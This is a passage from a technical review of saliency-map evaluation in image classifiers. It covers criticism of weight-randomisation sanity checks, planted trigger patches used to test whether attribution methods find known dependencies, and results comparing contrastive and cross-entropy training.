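Whether a method passes depends partly on the similarity measure, and not only for Integrated Gradients. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but on Inception v3 its SSIM after randomisation was among the highest, close to that of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. This may be because SSIM tends to score flat areas as similar, but all three methods would have failed a test that used only SSIM.

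### Criticism of the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a random network may respond to it, just as a trained network should. The two networks' saliency maps can then be similar even when the saliency method works perfectly.

They therefore built tasks where the correct map would differ from a random network's map. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Each photograph came from a different group of classes, and the label depended only on the one from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 to about 77 percent accuracy on this task. In their example images, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso for this network, but marked both photographs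 for a random one. Guided Backpropagation can thus reflect what a network has learned. However, the network could learn to ignore the second group of classes altogether, so Guided Backpropagation may still be unable to separate two classes that a network knows.

Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a failed weight test shows that, for some combinations of network, method and task, the architecture alone can produce something that looks like an explanation. It does not show that the method ignores the weights in general. But on a task where the method fails the test, agreement between trained networks is not evidence of what they learned. If untrained networks also mark the digit, for example, ten trained networks could agree on it because of their architecture alone, even if the digit is the right answer.

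Noise makes maps less alike, so a noisy method can easily pass the weight test. Low similarity therefore can't support the conclusion that *Disentangling Visual Transformers* draws from it, that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* also argues that a faithful map should partly survive the test. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay dark in the map whether the upper layers are trained or random. Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. If the values in one group entering a neuron are ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of values, and the larger values make a positive contribution, random weights give the smaller values an even larger contribution only about 3 percent of the time.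 In a ResNet, shortcuts also carry signals past each block of layers. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 left its class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so it was reasonable for its map to stay almost the same.

The same study compared the weight test with a test of faithfulness on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It replaced the highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred ones and measured how much the prediction worsened. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, almost the reverse of their ranking on the weight test. But blurring removes texture and edges, so this test may favour maps that mark edges, and an edge detector would have been a useful baseline here too. The study concludes that the weight test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all,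 but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. One version averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other replaces the similarity measure and instead measures how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random. This should remove the advantage of noisy maps, which are already complex and can't become much more so. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes the same two changes. Neither version tests whether the marked pixels affect the trained network's output.

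### Planted triggers

To judge whether a saliency explanation is reliable, it helps to know in advance what the network depends on. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created known dependencies by fine-tuning an ImageNet network on altered data so that 12 triggers changed its prediction. Four of the triggers were small patches. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made the network predict "bullfrog" 95.8 percent of the time, and a green star on a wallet made it predict "orangutan" 98 percent of the time. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

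Casper and colleagues applied 16 saliency methods to images containing a planted trigger patch, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and correlated each map with the area the patch covered. Most methods did little better than an edge detector, if at all. This should have been an easy test, because networks learn planted triggers particularly strongly and the test images already contained them. A developer looking for an unknown fault would first have to find an image that shows it.

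The correlation is a somewhat harsh measure. The patches were 64 by 64 pixels in images of 224 by 224, about 8 percent of the area. A map that evenly marked a quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the whole patch, even though the network may need only a quarter of the emoji. But the edge detector was scored with the same measure, and it had no access to the network.

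This evidence from planted triggers doesn't depend on whether networks agree, so it can't show whether the methods with more consistent maps found the triggers more often. Testing that would require planting the same trigger in many networks trained with different seeds.

### Contrastive training

*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) compares stability and faithfulness more closely. Ordinary classifiers learn by cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. Contrastive training instead teaches a network to give similar internal representations to images of the same class and different ones to images of different classes. The paper tests two versions, supervised contrastive loss and triplet loss, the second of which compares each image with one image of its own class and one of another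 class. A simple classifier then predicts labels from the representations.

The researchers trained five networks with different seeds for each kind of training, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on 50 ImageNet classes. They made saliency maps with Grad-CAM and with Eigen-CAM, which takes the main pattern in the last layer's feature maps and uses neither gradients nor the class.

A deletion test measures faithfulness, and a lower value means a more faithful map. Continuity is the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps made before and after adding slight noise to the image, and a higher value means a more stable map. Complexity is the entropy of the map, and a lower value means a more concentrated one.

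| Data and method | Training | Faithfulness (lower is better) | Continuity (higher is better) | Complexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM | Cross-entropy | 0.37 | 0.54 | 6.81 |
| | Contrastive | 0.27 | 0.57 | 6.39 |
| | Triplet | 0.32 | 0.57 | 6.71 |
| CIFAR-10, Eigen-CAM | Cross-entropy | 0.36 | 0.49 | 6.15 |
| | Contrastive | 0.26 | 0.69 | 6.00 |
| | Triplet | 0.32 | 0.80 | 6.05 |
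| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | Cross-entropy | 0.17 | 0.38 | 10.20 |
| | Contrastive | 0.10 | 0.61 | 9.70 |
| | Triplet | 0.19 | 0.39 | 10.07 |
| ImageNet, Eigen-CAM | Cross-entropy | 0.18 | 0.61 | 9.66 |
| | Contrastive | 0.13 | 0.66 | 9.40 |
| | Triplet | 0.22 | 0.45 | 10.04 |

Across kinds of training, the more stable maps were mostly also the more faithful ones. Supervised contrastive loss gave the most faithful and most concentrated maps in all four comparisons, and the most stable maps in three, counting a tie. The exception was Eigen-CAM on CIFAR-10, where triplet loss gave the most stable maps, at 0.80, but supervised contrastive loss gave more faithful ones.

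The pattern disappears when saliency methods are compared on the same networks. On ImageNet, Eigen-CAM's maps were more stable and more concentrated than Grad-CAM's for all three kinds of training, but slightly less faithful. This comparison is better for judging a saliency method because the networks are the same. When the training changes, the faithfulness score can change for reasons unrelated to the maps. If a network loses confidence quickly whichever pixels are removed, any map of it will get a low score. Arrighi and colleagues suggest that contrastive networks may cope better with damaged images, so that the test measures faithfulness more reliably for them, and that the maps of ordinary networks may not be less faithful. Removing pixels in random order would have given a baseline for each network.

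On ImageNet, the more stable maps distinguished less between classes. Grad-CAM's maps for two different classes had an SSIM of 0.34 with contrastive loss and 0.20 with cross-entropy. The contrastive networks were also less accurate, at 85.9 percent compared with 89.2 percent.

All these stability scores compare maps from one network. Arrighi and colleagues chose not to score agreement between networks, because recent research shows that networks trained on the same data often learn different features. Average faithfulness scores varied by at most about 0.01 across their five seeds, but an average over thousands of images can stay the same while individual maps change completely.

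### Agreement and faithfulness together

Saliency maps from different networks may agree or disagree, whether or not each map is faithful to its network. In each example below, the setup makes clear either what the network depends on or whether the map depends on the network.

| Agreement | Faithfulness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Loncour and colleagues' text classifiers on the "John" and "James" task, whose maps all marked the name that determined the label. |
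| High | Low | An edge detector in place of a saliency method. It gives every network the same map, whatever the network has learned. |
| Low | High | The gradient maps of $f_A = x_1$ and $f_B = x_2$, trained on images where the two pixels always match. The maps have no pixel in common, and each is correct for its own network. |
| Low | Low | Random noise in place of a saliency method, drawn afresh for each network. It does very well on the weight test and explains nothing. |
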